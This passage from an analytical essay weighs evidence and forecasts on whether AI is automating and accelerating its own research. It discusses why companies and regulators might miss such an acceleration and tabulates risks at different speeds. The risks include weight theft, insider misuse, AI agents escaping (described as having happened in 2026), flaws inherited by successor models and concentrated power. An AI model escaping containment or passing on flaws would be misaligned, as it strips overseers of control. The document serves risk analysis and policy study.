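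The actual gain seems to have been smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. If the gain since then is fourfold, as Anthropic's staff estimated, each point added about 9%, and the product of the three quantities is about 0.6. A product of 1 would have required a roughly tenfold gain over those 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high and conclude that AI progress is probably not yet sustaining its own acceleration.

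That conclusion could easily be wrong. They also list an estimate that algorithms become ten times as efficient every year, not three times. With that figure, *r* roughly doubles and the product rises to about 1.2, above the threshold. An average over 16 points can also hide a recent change. If the gain had risen from twofold to fourfold over the last four points alone, each of those points would have been worth about 19%.

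Two members of the group call the calibration "very loose" in a note for METR (2026) and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The estimate is most useful for tracking change. If companies published the same figures every few months, outsiders could see whether the product was approaching 1.

An acceleration might also stop early. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help more with some parts of research than others, which could cause short spurts of growth. For example, if a company's code uses half of what its chips can do, better code can at most double the speed. The parts of research that AI cannot improve would then limit further progress.

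Progress might also be confined to tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as programming and mathematics. A model could become brilliant at these and remain mediocre at running an organisation or understanding people. Even this narrow acceleration could quickly make models much better at hacking, because it is easy to check whether a hacking attempt worked. It would be less useful to a group that wanted AI to replace the officials and soldiers it would otherwise need for a coup.

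### Whether outsiders would notice

AI can improve through better software without a new data centre that outsiders would notice. Eth and Davidson warn that most proposals for regulating AI rely on tracking hardware, and that fast software progress would quickly make these proposals outdated.

A company might not notice at first when improvements in its AI start to compound. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models this with a number like the one epidemiologists use for the spread of a disease. If the number is above 1, the effects of each small improvement grow from one generation of AI to the next, and if it is below 1, they die away. Speed alone is a poor warning sign, because the number can pass 1 before the company's progress looks unusually fast, just as an epidemic can begin with a few cases. Progress can also be very fast while the number is below 1, for example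 because the company has bought a lot of chips.

If AI improved faster, a lead of a given length would be worth more, and the same delay between internal use and release would hide a larger gap in capability. With a three-month delay, the internal model would be 1.7 times as capable as the public one if some ability doubled every four months, but eight times as capable if it doubled every month. The lead that Axios' sources described would be consistent with such an acceleration, but a company could also gain a lead just by releasing less.

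More disclosure by companies would help outsiders tell the difference. Cunningham and colleagues would most like companies to publish how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending between people and computing power, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. Charnock and colleagues also suggest disclosing how long agents work without human direction and what share of changes to the training process an expert reviews.

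Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that if one company published figures showing a large shift of computing power towards internal use, its competitors might feel compelled to do the same. They suggest giving the most sensitive figures to regulators or to outside reviewers bound by confidentiality. These outsiders could then detect an acceleration without encouraging a race, but this would help only if they understood the figures and could act on them in time.

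### Fast and slow forecasts

Some forecasters expect automation to come very soon. In February 2026, the Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicted that within a year or two each leading company's effective workforce would grow from a few thousand to tens of thousands and then hundreds of thousands, nearly all of it AI. The predicted growth in numbers may be on course, given Anthropic's 30,000 agents, but research has not sped up in proportion.

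In May, Jack Clark of Anthropic estimated a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system would be able to build its own successor without human help. OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher that same year.

Clark and OpenAI are well placed to predict AI progress, but OpenAI and Clark's employer both raise money on the promise that it will be rapid. Apollo's November forecast of a full handoff in 2027 or 2028 relies partly on Clark's and OpenAI's predictions, so it adds less independent support than it seems to.

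Other forecasters expect slower progress. In a pilot study that METR published in August 2025, experts gave a median 20% chance that the growth rate of effective computing power, which combines more chips with better algorithms, would triple by 2029. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions, gave 8%. The study is more than a year old, and both groups might give higher figures after the progress of 2026.

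METR researchers whom Pistillo cites extrapolated the growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete. They estimated with 80% confidence that a model able to do a month's software work would arrive between late 2028 and early 2031. Doing a month's software work is still much less than running a research programme.

Politics could slow progress further. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Data may be another limit. People still have to design much of the material that models learn from, although AI could take over some of that work too.

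Part of the disagreement comes from asking different questions. Clark forecast whether AI could do the research, not whether progress would then accelerate. Eth and Davidson put the probability of acceleration at 30 to 60%, assuming that AI had automated all the research, the stock of computers stayed fixed and society did not intervene. Multiplying this by Clark's probability suggests an 18 to 36% chance that full automation arrives by the end of 2028 and sets off an intelligence explosion. The calculation is crude because it combines forecasts by different people under different assumptions, but it shows that someone can accept Clark's forecast and still be fairly close to METR's experts.

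The measurements from 2026 best fit a modest but growing speed-up in AI research. They don't justify confidence that an intelligence explosion is close, or that one is decades away. A plan for internal deployment that is safe only if automation stays slow would therefore be risky.

### What would stand at each speed

Automation of AI research could be slow, moderate or fast. Under slow automation, AI less than doubles the speed of research, and people still decide what to work on. Under moderate automation, research runs two to five times as fast and agents make many smaller decisions, but further progress still needs people or new chips. Under fast automation, AI does nearly all the research, and each advance makes the next come sooner.

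Theft, insider misuse and escapes can happen even if AI doesn't speed up AI research. A thief can profit from a lead of a few months, and an employee can misuse an unfiltered model whether or not it helps to build the next one. The break-ins of 2026 happened while people still directed most AI research. Faster automation would make all three more dangerous because it would widen the gap between internal models and those that defenders can use.

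Losing warning signs matters more as AI research speeds up. If a company's internal model is only slightly better than its public one, outsiders can guess what it might do. If automation makes research much faster, the company could go through several generations of models before customers saw the first, and a warning about a dangerous ability could arrive after the company had built a stronger model.

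AI models can pass flaws on to their successors without an intelligence explosion, but faster progress makes those flaws harder to catch. When progress is slow, people have months to examine each model. Cunningham and colleagues point out that sudden gains in capability would leave less time to put safeguards in place. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that full self-improvement might increase the risk of people losing control. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, has called letting AI systems train themselves "the ultimate risk", according to Pistillo.

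The risk of concentrated power depends most on how much AI speeds up research. If research is only slightly faster, rivals can catch up within months, and no small group keeps a decisive lead for long. Cunningham and colleagues expect that under a rapid acceleration, even a small difference in technical skill between companies could become a large difference in power. If several companies accelerated together, none would have exclusive access to the most capable AI, but all might leave governments and the public far behind.

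| Part of the case | Slow automation | Moderate automation | Fast automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights | Stands: the thief gains a lead of months | Stronger: each month of lead is worth more | Strongest: the thief could start automated research too |
| Insider misuse | Stands wherever staff can use unfiltered models | Stronger: defenders' public models fall further behind | Strongest: public models may offer little defence |
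| Escapes | Stands: agents broke out in 2026 | Stronger: more agents work with less supervision | Strongest: people have little time to contain them |
| Lost warning signs | Limited: the public sees similar models fairly soon | Stands: outsiders know only older, weaker models | Strongest: warnings may arrive several generations late |
| Inherited flaws | Possible: people have time to find them | Stands if agents control training data or tests | Strongest: flaws may spread between human checks |
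| Concentrated power | Weak: rivals can catch up | Uncertain: it depends on how fast rivals move | Stands if one company pulls ahead alone |
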